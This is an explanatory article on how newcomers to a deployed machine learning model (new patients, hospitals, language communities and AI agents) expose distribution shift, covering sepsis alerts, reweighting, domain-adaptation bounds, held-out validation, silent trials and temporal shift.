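# Newcomers as a Stress Test for Deployed Machine Learning Models

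## What is a newcomer to a deployed model?

Machine learning models generalise from past examples to new cases. A hospital model uses earlier patients' records to estimate who is about to fall ill, and a spam filter sorts today's mail based on earlier mail. A model is deployed when an organisation puts its predictions to practical use. A newcomer is a person, institution, language community or software agent that enters that use after the developers have collected their data. An incumbent is a user or group already present in that data. Accuracy figures from before launch are measured on incumbents, and whether they hold for newcomers is unknown until somebody checks. Researchers usually treat this problem as part of dataset shift, or distribution shift, which is the mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use.

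A well-documented case concerns sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, supplies a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score between 0 and 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*) and alerts staff when it is high enough. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the original version used fixed coefficients, and only the version released in November 2022 trains on local patients. In April 2020, less than a month after its first Covid-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses were reporting too many of them. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson,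 Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to a change in who the patients were. The pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis found in the older records. One of these researchers chaired the committee that switched the model off.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that 953 of 10,159 patients a day, or 9%, set off an alert three weeks before the first Covid-19 case. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 did, or 21%. Part of the rise came from hospitals cancelling elective surgery, which left patients who were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the rate only to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were more ill than before, or ill in a different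 way. Whether those alerts were wrong is unknown, because the study did not measure the model's accuracy. Many may have been for patients in real danger, since more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

Reference data are the data that developers used to train, calibrate or last check a model. For the Epic score in April 2020, these data came from patients seen before the pandemic. A label is the correct answer for a case, which here means whether the patient had sepsis. Labels often arrive late or never. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that people running a deployed model normally do not see labels unless they set up a system for annotating cases as they come in.

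A threshold is the score above which the output triggers an action. Wong and colleagues used a threshold of 6. Setting a threshold is a judgement about harm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ovarian surgery. Operating extensively on every woman with at least a 10% predicted risk of cancer means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. This ratio holds only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a calibrated model gives a risk of 10%, about one in ten has the disease.

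AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ovarian cancer model reached 0.91 on 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave this figure unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for major surgery. A model can therefore still rank newcomers well while a threshold chosen for incumbents leads to wrong decisions about them.

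Nearly every hospital patient technically meets the definition of a newcomer, since most of this week's patients were not there last year. Most of them do not harm the model's performance because they resemble people in the reference data. Performance can drop when newcomers are of a kind that the data lacked or barely contained, but it does not always. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of datasets for testing models on real-world shifts, also lists several shifts that did not lower performance, including one across different reviewers on Yelp.

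### The arithmetic of a mixed population

Koh and colleagues describe a population as a mixture of domains. A domain is a group of cases that belong together, such as the patients of one hospital or the reviews by one user, and each domain has a weight equal to its share of the data. A newcomer group has a weight of zero in the reference data and a weight above zero in use. With just two groups, and with π for the newcomers' share of today's cases, the overall error is a weighted average:

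overall error = (1 − π) × incumbents' error + π × newcomers' error

Suppose that newcomers make up 1% of cases, and that the model errs on 5% of incumbents and 30% of newcomers. In 10,000 cases, it makes 495 mistakes on 9,900 incumbents and 30 on 100 newcomers, an overall error rate of 5.25%. If every case were an incumbent, the rate would be 5%. The model errs six times as often on newcomers, yet they raise the overall error rate by only a quarter of a percentage point, a change that takes tens of thousands of labelled cases to distinguish from chance.

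Subtracting the incumbents' error from both sides gives the rise in total error: π × (newcomers' error − incumbents' error). The rise depends only on this product, so very different situations can produce the same rise. For example, the total would also reach 5.25% if newcomers made up 5% of cases and had an error of 10%, a larger group with a much lower error than in the original example.

π is measured in cases, not people, so one heavy user can outweigh a hundred occasional ones. The formula applies to any average over single cases, such as an error rate. It does not apply to AUROC, which compares pairs of cases, because some pairs in a mixed population consist of one newcomer and one incumbent. The formula also takes as given the incumbents' error, which may be changing too.

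The arrival of a newcomer resembles subpopulation shift, which is a good deal easier to handle. Koh and colleagues distinguish domain generalisation, where a model faces domains absent from its training data, from subpopulation shift, where familiar domains appear in new proportions. Matsuno (2025), in *Source Component Shift Adaptation via Offline Decomposition and Online Mixing Approach*, studies a version of subpopulation shift in which the sources are fixed but their shares drift over time, for example when factories supply varying proportions of a product. The method fits one predictor to each source in advance and afterwards adjusts only the weights. Matsuno explicitly assumes that every source appeared somewhere in the training data. A true newcomer violates this assumption, because no existing predictor corresponds to it. In practice the boundary is blurry, since a group may have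 been present in the reference data at a very low frequency.

### Three ways in which a newcomer can differ

Let x be the inputs, such as a patient's measurements, and y the label. A dataset has a distribution of inputs, p(x), a distribution of labels, p(y), and a probability of each label given the inputs, p(y|x). The standard types of shift differ in which of these change and which stay fixed.

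In covariate shift, the inputs change while p(y|x) stays the same. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic for both. An ideal model would still predict well, but a real one has had few training examples similar to the newcomers and may have learned a shortcut that fails on them. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted to build a blood test for a disease of older men and, short of healthy older volunteers, took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormones or diet. Healthy older men, whom the test would need to identify as healthy, would have been newcomers from the day it launched.

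Prevalence shift, also called label shift, changes the share of each outcome, while cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Guan and colleagues imagine a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis moving to one where 20% do. The odds of sepsis rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and by Bayes' rule every patient's true odds rise by the same factor. If the model gives a patient a 5% risk, the true risk is about 10.6%. With an alert threshold of 10%, this patient should trigger an alert but does not. The AUROC does not change, because septic and non-septic patients each look the same as before.

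Under concept shift, the same input has a different correct answer. *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this with the names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States. A translation system that has learned one region's usage will misinterpret a newcomer from another region, even if the newcomer types the same words as an incumbent. More data from incumbents won't help, because the system was already right for them.

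Real newcomers seldom fit only one type. For example, a hospital that screens all its other adult patients for sepsis with the SIRS criteria, an older checklist of temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white blood cells, might extend the screening to women giving birth. The inputs would change. *Diagnostic Performance and Limitations of Routine Vital Signs and Early Warning Scores* (Elshaikh, Elawad and colleagues, 2026) lists pain, blood loss, anaesthesia and fluid shifts among the things that can disturb vital signs after childbirth without any serious infection. The prevalence would change too, because sepsis is rare among women who come in to deliver. The meaning of the signs would also change. The California Maternal Quality Care Collaborative (CMQCC) warns that many healthy pregnant women will meet the SIRS criteria without an infection.

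Main, Fuller and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Characteristics of Sepsis Screening Tools During Delivery Admissions*, measured the effect with records from 59 hospitals, comparing 647 women who had sepsis with 2,588 who did not. SIRS raised a false alarm for 21.3% of the women without sepsis. Criteria adjusted for pregnancy raised one for 6.9%, while detecting sepsis at a similar rate. The false-alarm rate is calculated only among women without sepsis, so the rarity of sepsis cannot explain the gap, which has to come from what is normal in this group. The adjusted criteria had an AUROC of 0.92 in this comparison but only 0.67 among women with an infection of the womb, so a tool that suits one group of newcomers can still work poorly for a subgroup.

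Strictly speaking, no case can be all three types at once, because each definition holds something fixed that the others allow to change. Raschka (2024), in *Data Distribution Shifts*, uses "domain shift" for when both the inputs and their relation to the answer change, and warns that the literature uses the term inconsistently. The three names are most useful as a list of things to check.

### Newcomers, the passage of time and people who adapt

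Population shift is a change in the mix of who or what a model is applied to. Temporal shift is any change in the data between an earlier and a later period, whatever its cause. Each can occur without the other. Two hospitals compared on the same day differ in population but not in time. When a laboratory adopts a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, the data shift over time even if the patients stay the same, because a detectable level now has a different clinical meaning. Finlayson and colleagues give this as an example of dataset shift. A statistical comparison of old data with new does not show whether the population changed or something else did. Guan and colleagues note that comparing two sites and comparing two periods are mathematically the same operation.

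In products with growing audiences, the arrival of new users is easy to confuse with a change in existing users' behaviour. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) observe in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* that existing users may change their behaviour while new users arrive, and that both alter the stream of requests. Telling them apart requires some record of user identity. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot, had no marker for a user's first conversation, so they counted users as new if they had been absent from the logs for the previous three months. *HORIZON* (2026), a benchmark for modelling user behaviour, holds some users out of training entirely and sets a fixed cut-off date, so that unfamiliar users and unfamiliar dates can be examined separately.

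An existing user with new habits is thus not a newcomer, though the new habits may be just as unlike the model's training data. Someone who changes in response to the model is not a newcomer either. In a toy example from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a lender discovers that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than those in sneakers, and starts to lend accordingly. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, though nobody has become more creditworthy. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a realistic counterpart, in which borrowers alter their payment patterns to suit a credit model. It also classes adversarial attacks, inputs that someone has altered to force a different output, as performative prediction.

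One way to distinguish newcomers from people who adapt to a model is to ask whether the change would have happened without the model. The sepsis alert did not bring Covid-19 patients to Michigan, but the borrower's new payment pattern exists only because of the credit model. This matters in practice because a developer can collect data on newcomers, retrain, and expect the improvement to last, whereas people who adapt will respond to the retrained model too.

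Most deployed systems face some of both. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at any moment as a mixture of a share 1 − α that responds to the model and a share α that changes for outside reasons. This resembles the formula for newcomers and incumbents, but it divides the data by cause instead of by person, so the two divisions may not match. For example, a lenient credit model might attract applicants who would never have approached the bank otherwise, and these newcomers would be there because of the model, not for outside reasons. Lee and Zrnic prove that regular retraining keeps up when the outside part changes slowly, provided that people do not react too strongly to each new version. When the outside part jumps unpredictably, a model retrained on the latest data is always out of date.

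### Four kinds of newcomer

The simplest newcomer is an individual user who signs up for a product after its developers have trained the model on other people's behaviour. An institution can also be a newcomer, and it brings its own population, equipment and record-keeping. This happens when a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere or, in an example from Finlayson and colleagues, when an urban hospital acquires rural primary care practices. A language community becomes a newcomer when people start using a system in a language that was scarce in its training data. The most recent kind is the AI agent, a system driven by a language model that browses, books or buys for a person or organisation, often on websites designed only for human visitors.

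## Which assumptions does a newcomer test, and can the test be run before launch?

A model's accuracy for a new user, hospital, language community or AI agent depends on assumptions that its developers made, often without writing them down. Five matter most for newcomers, and developers can check some of these before launch.

### Five assumptions

The most obvious assumption is coverage, that the reference data contain cases similar to each case the model will receive. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) scored patients at external hospitals by their similarity to those in the development data. In every comparison, performance was markedly worse for the dissimilar patients, who made up a substantial share of patients at three of the hospitals.

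Training data that covers a newcomer's inputs does not help if the same input has a different correct answer for the newcomer. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter trained on current users' mail and then used for a new user. The old mail is useful only if users mostly agree on what spam is.

Developers also assume that their list of categories is complete. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) combines heart recordings from five sources. One of these, a largely German collection, has no cases of right bundle branch block, a fault in how electrical signals travel through the heart. In one of the Chinese sources, 1,858 of 6,110 recordings show it. A model trained only on the German data could not learn the diagnosis.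 The study's AUROC figures do not reflect this failure, because the researchers had to exclude any diagnosis missing from the training or test data in each comparison. Similarly, a website that sorts its visitors into human customers and malicious bots has no category for a customer's AI agent.

Newcomers also test the assumption that a threshold chosen on old cases will suit new ones. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads kidney ultrasounds of infants and predicts whether a blockage will need surgery. The team chose a threshold meant to catch 90% of the kidneys that needed surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, the model caught 92% of them and correctly cleared 69% of the others. On later patients, after the team had repaired a fault in the image files, a threshold chosen in the same way caught 99% but correctly cleared only 26%, even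 though the AUROC was still 0.84.

Finally, many error guarantees assume that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Suppose a team has recorded the size of the model's error on each of 99 old cases. If the next case is exchangeable with them, it has a 1 in 100 chance of producing the largest error of the hundred, whatever the model is. Conformal methods, which attach a margin of error to each prediction, base their guarantees on this kind of counting. The 1 in 100 figure is wrong if the hundredth case comes from a group that the model handles badly. Exchangeability is the most demanding of the five assumptions because it fails as soon as the mix of cases changes, even if every new case resembles many old ones.

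### Reweighting the old cases

When only the mix has changed, developers can correct for it without any new labels. Importance weighting counts each old case more or less heavily, depending on how common its kind is among the new cases:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The weight w(x) is p_new(x) / p_old(x), where p_old(x) is the frequency of input x in the reference data and p_new(x) is its frequency in current use. Multiplying each old case's error by its weight and averaging the results gives the expected error on the new mix, because p_old(x) × w(x) = p_new(x).

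Suppose that 80% of the patients in the reference data are adults under 65 and 20% are older, and that the model errs on 5% of the younger patients and 15% of the older ones, for an overall error of 7%. A new clinic has equal numbers of each. To match the clinic, each younger patient in the reference data gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older patient gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which raises the estimated error to 10%. This estimate is correct as long as the model errs just as often on a 70-year-old at the new clinic as on one in the old data. Weighting cannot correct for concept shift, because all the labels still come from incumbents.

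Reweighting also fails where p_old(x) is zero. Suppose the clinic's patients are 45% younger adults, 45% older adults and 10% children, and the reference data contain no children. Calculating a child's weight would require dividing by zero, and there are no children's cases to apply it to. The weighted errors on the old cases sum to 9%. Children could add between 0 and 10 percentage points, so the true error rate is between 9% and 19%. One warning sign is that the weights now average 0.9 instead of 1. Software commonly rescales weights to average 1, which would remove this sign and give an estimated error rate of 10%.

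A very small p_old(x) is nearly as bad. If only one of 1,000 old cases is a child, but 10% of the new patients are children, that child gets a weight of 100. The 1,000 cases are then worth only about 90 equally weighted ones by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², and the estimate depends heavily on whether the model was right about that one child.

### A ceiling on the newcomers' error

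Ben-David and colleagues proved a more general result, which does not assume that newcomers and incumbents share the same correct answers. Let S be the source domain, here the incumbents, and T the target domain, here the newcomers. Let h be a classifier from some family H, such as all linear classifiers. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the classifier's error on newcomers. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is its error on incumbents, which developers can estimate from labelled reference data.

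The next term, ½ d(S, T), is half the divergence between the two groups, and it measures how much they differ in ways that classifiers in H can detect. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on incumbents and how often it disagrees on newcomers. Estimating it requires inputs from both groups but no labels. In practice, researchers approximate it by marking old cases 0 and new cases 1 and training a classifier to tell them apart. The more accurately the classifier separates them, the larger the estimated divergence.

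The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error on incumbents and error on newcomers that any single classifier in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in H serves both groups well. Estimating λ requires labels from newcomers because it includes the error on them.

The proof uses the best joint classifier, h\*. On newcomers, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on newcomers is at most their disagreement rate on incumbents plus ½ d(S, T). On incumbents, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Combining these bounds gives the three terms.

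The spam filter shows how much can depend on λ. Suppose a new user receives the same mix of mail as everyone else, and 20% of it is newsletters, which existing users regard as spam but the new user wants. A filter that is perfect for existing users has ε_S = 0, and the divergence is zero because the mail is identical. These are the only terms in the bound that developers could measure without the new user's labels. Yet the filter is wrong about 20% of the new user's mail. Any filter must get the newsletters wrong for one side or the other, so λ is 0.20 and the bound equals the true error.

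Ben-David and colleagues consider a small λ the most relevant case for their setting. That assumption is reasonable for many tasks, but it concerns people whose labels nobody has seen yet.

As a numerical guarantee, the bound is often too loose to be useful. Estimating the divergence from m unlabelled cases on each side adds an allowance for chance of

4 √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

where v, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family is and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. For linear classifiers with 99 inputs, v is 100. With 100,000 cases from each side and δ at 5%, the allowance alone is about 0.63. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this rules out very little. The bound is more useful for separating what unlabelled data can reveal from what they cannot.

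### Models that tie on incumbents

Another limitation of the bound is that it gives the same ceiling to any two classifiers in the family that have the same error on incumbents, although their errors on newcomers may be very different. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how common such differences are. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Which of these models the developers get depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training).

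In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues used the UK Biobank, a large British medical database, to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that a model can use one in place of another, so researchers usually sort them into clusters and keep one variant from each. The team built 1,000 predictors by randomly choosing which variant represented each cluster. All 1,000 performed about equally well on British test data, but their results varied far more on people whom the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The standard method of choosing variants did slightly better than the random choices on the British data, but no better on the other group.

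The models here were trained on the same data, but some transferred acceptably to newcomers and others did not, so the mismatch between populations does not fully explain the failures. The British test scores were almost no help in predicting which models would transfer. The same study also compared ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, trained identically except for the seed. Their AUROC varied more on a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test set. Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

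Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) later found the same pattern in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they adapted a speech model six times on 460 hours of read English, again changing only the seed. The word error rates of the six versions differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on unused recordings from the same collection, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The version with the lowest error on the familiar recordings had the highest on Common Voice. With a decoder four times as large, three versions with different seeds still differed by 2.66 points on Common Voice and only 0.06 on the familiar collection.

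The study also found that the seed had much less influence on the gaps between demographic groups with 960 hours of more varied speech, although some influence remained. Extra training passes over the original 460 hours did not reduce the seed's influence. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that, because of differences between seeds, more evidence is needed to call one model better than another.

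### Holding out whole groups

To choose between tied models, developers need test data that differ from the incumbents' data in the way newcomers' data will. They can simulate newcomers before launch by holding out a group they already have from training and testing on it. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise first deciding what will be new at deployment, whether a record, a person, a device or a hospital, and then splitting the data by that unit.

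Suppose ten people each supply 20 voice recordings, and five of them have a disease that leaves no trace in the voice. A random split puts 80% of the recordings into the training set, about 16 from each person. A model that can tell the ten voices apart can match each voice to its owner's diagnosis and be right about every recording in the test set, but it can only guess the diagnosis of an eleventh person. Holding out all the recordings of some of the people would expose this problem before launch, because their voices would be new to the model.

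Repeating the random split would give a stable score, but the score still wouldn't measure how well the model works on new people. Leaving out one recording at a time has the same problem, because that person's other 19 recordings stay in the training set. Baygin and colleagues make the related point that 600 stretches of brain recording from 30 people amount to 30 independent units when the claim is about new people.

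Sometimes the leak is part of the model's design. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) describes a model with a separate adjustment for each hospital. When the researchers split 813 hospital stays at random within each hospital, every hospital appeared in every training set, so the model always had an adjustment for it. The model had no adjustments for 20 other hospitals, so the researchers had to make predictions for the 626 stays there without them.

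Holding out the wrong kind of group can also mislead. Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, studied the detection of Parkinson's disease from the way people walk. They placed each of the 133 participants entirely in either the training data or the test data, and the model reached an AUROC of 0.88. But one site had supplied only patients and another only healthy controls, and a model given only the site name reached 0.96. At the one site with both patients and controls, a model using the walking data scored 0.67, and one trained at the other two sites scored 0.58. Only 35 people attended that site, so both figures are consistent with either guessing or a useful model. The 0.88 applies to new participants at familiar sites and is not good evidence that the model would do as well at a new clinic.

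### How well does a held-out group predict the next one?

In leave-one-group-out testing, developers hide each group in turn, train on the rest and average the scores on the hidden groups. Leinonen and colleagues checked how accurately this forecasts performance on a new source. They treated each of their five ECG sources in turn as the newcomer and trained four types of model on the other four sources. Using only those four sources, they forecast the AUROC on the newcomer in two ways, once by splitting the pooled recordings at random and once by leaving out one source at a time. In the table, a positive average error means the forecasts were too optimistic on average, and a negative one means they were too pessimistic. The typical error is a root mean square, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out.

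| Model | Average error, random split | Average error, source left out | Typical error, random split | Typical error, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Random splits were too optimistic for every model. Leaving out a source removed most of this bias, but for the two neural networks the typical error hardly shrank. The forecasts were about right on average but could still be far off for a particular newcomer. The figures are rough because there were only five sources.

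A model's performance can vary widely between groups. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* covers 328 dialysis patients at four centres. The AUROC was 0.70 when the researchers corrected for optimism by resampling patients, and 0.60 when they held out centres. It ranged from 0.46 to 0.79 across individual centres, so the average would be a poor guide to performance at a fifth.

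Developers can hold out only groups they already have data from. If five hospitals have each been held out in turn and a sixth is exchangeable with them, there is still roughly a one in six chance that the model will do worse at the sixth than at any of the five. Lowering that chance to one in twenty would take 19 hospitals. The sixth may well not be exchangeable, because hospitals that share data with a developer often have something in common, such as a region, a record system or a research department, that later adopters may lack. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* held out each of seven Chinese hospitals in turn, and the AUROC, averaged over categories, fell from 0.77 to 0.68. The researchers call this only "quasi-external validation", because all seven hospitals are in Sichuan and follow the same surveillance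 protocol and laboratory workflow.

More variety in the training data does not guarantee a better result. *REVELIO* (2025), a study of models that estimate mental workload, held out entire activities from training. On driving, the AUROC fell to 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Training on several activities significantly outperformed training on the best single activity in only one of eight comparisons.

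Scores on held-out domains may also be a poor guide for choosing between models. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) designed a selection rule using two collections of images. The rule kept the 16 of 64 settings that did best on a random split, then picked the one with the best and steadiest scores on held-out domains. Zaveri fixed the rule before trying it on 14 domains from two other collections. Compared with choosing by random split alone, the rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.10 percentage points (95% interval −0.69 to +0.96). It did better in five domains and worse in nine, ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. Because the interval includes both small gains and small losses, the experiment does not show that such rules never work.

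None of these experiments followed groups that joined a system after launch. Zaveri's comes closest because its test collections weren't used to design the rule, but they were existing image benchmarks. The strongest reason to hold out groups is therefore to avoid inflated scores. It is much less certain that held-out scores predict performance on groups that join later. Developers who know when each group joined could check this more directly by training on the early groups and testing on the late ones.

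### Running the model silently

A silent trial runs the model on real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its outputs. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists other names for this, including "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation".

Kwong and colleagues ran their kidney model this way on 150 new patients from August to December 2020, without showing its predictions to the treating doctors. The AUROC fell from 0.90 on the random split to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51, although differences in both had seemed a likely cause of the drop. The new patients were younger, at an average of 35 weeks instead of 61, and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right side.

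The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUROC rose to 0.84. The collapse had little to do with who the patients were, so collecting more data on younger infants would not have fixed it. No split of the original data could have revealed the problem, because all of those images had been processed the same way.

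The team then retrained the model with the silent-trial data included and tested it on a second group of new patients. The AUROC was 0.92, and the model caught 99% of the kidneys that needed surgery. It cleared only 52% of the others, so the threshold was still stricter than the team had intended.

Silent trials also allow a hospital to estimate how many alerts its staff would receive and to check results for subgroups, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends. But they include only people who arrive at participating sites during the trial, and they cannot show how staff will respond to the alerts. They still depend on labels. For the kidney model, the label was whether the child had surgery, which the researchers had to collect afterwards.

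*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC. Far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what was true of the patients in the clinic, and those that did varied greatly in how thoroughly they checked.

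## When usage changes over time, is it new people or old people changing?

Developers can estimate how a model will perform over time by training it on data from before a certain date and testing it on data from after. Models usually do worse on the later data. Developers cannot tell why from the dates alone, because between the two periods some people left, others arrived, and those who stayed may have changed their behaviour.

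### How much worse do models do on later data?

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) splits five datasets by date to create six tasks. In one, a model trained on American high school yearbook portraits from before 1970 classifies students in later portraits as male or female. The hospital records are split at the end of 2013. The table gives the scores with ordinary training as percentages of correct answers, except for predicting deaths in hospital, where the score is the AUROC multiplied by 100.

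| Task | Score on the training period | Score on the later period | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of student, from yearbook portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use, from satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Topic of a news story, from headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Field of a research paper, from title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

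Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but the scores in the table fall by an average of 11.5 points, or about 15% of their starting values. None of the 12 other training methods they tried was consistently better. They included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially, so the results show how large the losses can be but not how common they are.

The yearbook task also shows that a date can reveal little about newcomers. Students normally sit for a senior portrait once, so practically everyone photographed after 1970 was new to the model. But the people in the held-out photos from before 1970 were also new to it, and it classified 98% of those photos correctly. The model had trouble with unfamiliar people only after hairstyles, clothing and photography had changed.

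More recent results suggest that the size of the drop depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on all the yearbook photos up to a given year, tested them on later years, and repeated this for many cut-off years. The most accurate networks correctly classified about 93% of photos from the period they were trained up to and 79% of photos from later years. Models built on a fixed, pretrained image encoder lost only 8 to 10 points, but they started from a lower accuracy. Most models lost only about 3 points of AUROC when sorting research papers into seven fields by title and abstract.

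A lower score on later data may mean that the model has failed to adapt or that the data have become harder for any model. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) notes that the usual measures cannot tell these two explanations apart.

### What changed in the insurance claims?

To avoid mistaking harder cases for a shift, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, trained one model on last year's data and another on this year's, then tested both on this year's. If this year's cases are simply harder, both models should do worse, so they counted a shift only if the newer model did significantly better and its AUROC was more than 0.01 higher.

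The data covered more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The models predicted 242 outcomes, such as a first diagnosis of type 2 diabetes or an abnormal blood test in the next three months. Counting each outcome in each year as a separate task gave 1,010 tasks between 2015 and 2020. The researchers found a shift in the population as a whole in 98 of these tasks (9.7%), and a shift in at least one subgroup in 93.0% of them.

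Part of this gap comes from how Ji and colleagues looked for subgroups. Their algorithm searched for cases where the newer model was closer to the truth, and it could use the outcome to define a subgroup. It could therefore combine patients who fell ill and got a higher risk score from the newer model with patients who stayed well and got a lower one. The newer model would look better on that subgroup even if the two models differed only by chance. For one outcome, they checked that models from different years differed more than two models from the same year. Still, 93.0% probably overstates how often an insurer could have identified in advance a group of patients for whom the old model was out of date.

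The more common method, comparing one model's score this year with its score last year, flagged 72 tasks, of which only 37 were among the 98. For example, it did not flag colonoscopies in 2020, because the 2019 model's AUROC was higher in 2020 than in 2019. Yet the share of people having a colonoscopy had fallen from 1.2% to 0.8%, and the 2019 model was clearly worse than the 2020 model at predicting who would have one.

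Many of the shifts did not require any new patients. Sixty-two of the 98 were in 2020, when people put off routine care because of the pandemic. Insurance claims for diabetes fell that year while prescriptions of metformin, a diabetes drug, rose, which suggests the same patients were still ill but visiting doctors less often. Thirty-two of the 36 earlier shifts involved laboratory results. Some of these arose because laboratories had switched to a different formula for estimating kidney function and recorded the result under a new name. When the researchers merged the old and new names into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models performed equally well on 2018 data.

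New members of the insurance plan were largely absent from the study. Ji and colleagues included people only if the insurer had records for at least 95% of the previous year, or of the previous three years when predicting a first diagnosis. Someone who joined in January would not have entered the data until about the following January. The results are therefore good evidence that models can become outdated for established members, but they cannot show how well the models worked for people in their first months on the plan.

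### Stayers, leavers and arrivals

With a record of who was present in each period, the change in an average can be split into three parts. Let M₀ be the average per user in the first period and M₁ the average in the second. Stayers are present in both periods, with an average of S₀ in the first and S₁ in the second. Leavers are present only in the first, where they make up a share q of users and have an average of L₀. Arrivals are present only in the second, where they make up a share π and have an average of N₁. Then

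M₁ − M₀ = (1 − π)(S₁ − S₀) + (1 − π)q(S₀ − L₀) + π(N₁ − M₀)

The first part is the change in the stayers' behaviour. The second is the effect of losing people who differed from the stayers, and the third is the effect of gaining people who differ from the old average.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users in January, and 20 of them leave by June. The 80 stayers write 20 words per message in January and 21 in June. The leavers wrote 10, so the January average is 18. Another 80 people join, and they write 29 words per message, which brings the June average to 25. The average has risen by 7 words:

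- stayers contribute 0.5 × (21 − 20) = 0.5 words;
- leavers contribute 0.5 × 0.2 × (20 − 10) = 1 word;
- arrivals contribute 0.5 × (29 − 18) = 5.5 words.

Messages from users who stayed grew only 5% longer, while the average across all users grew 39%, so the average alone would overstate how much individual users had learned to write longer messages.

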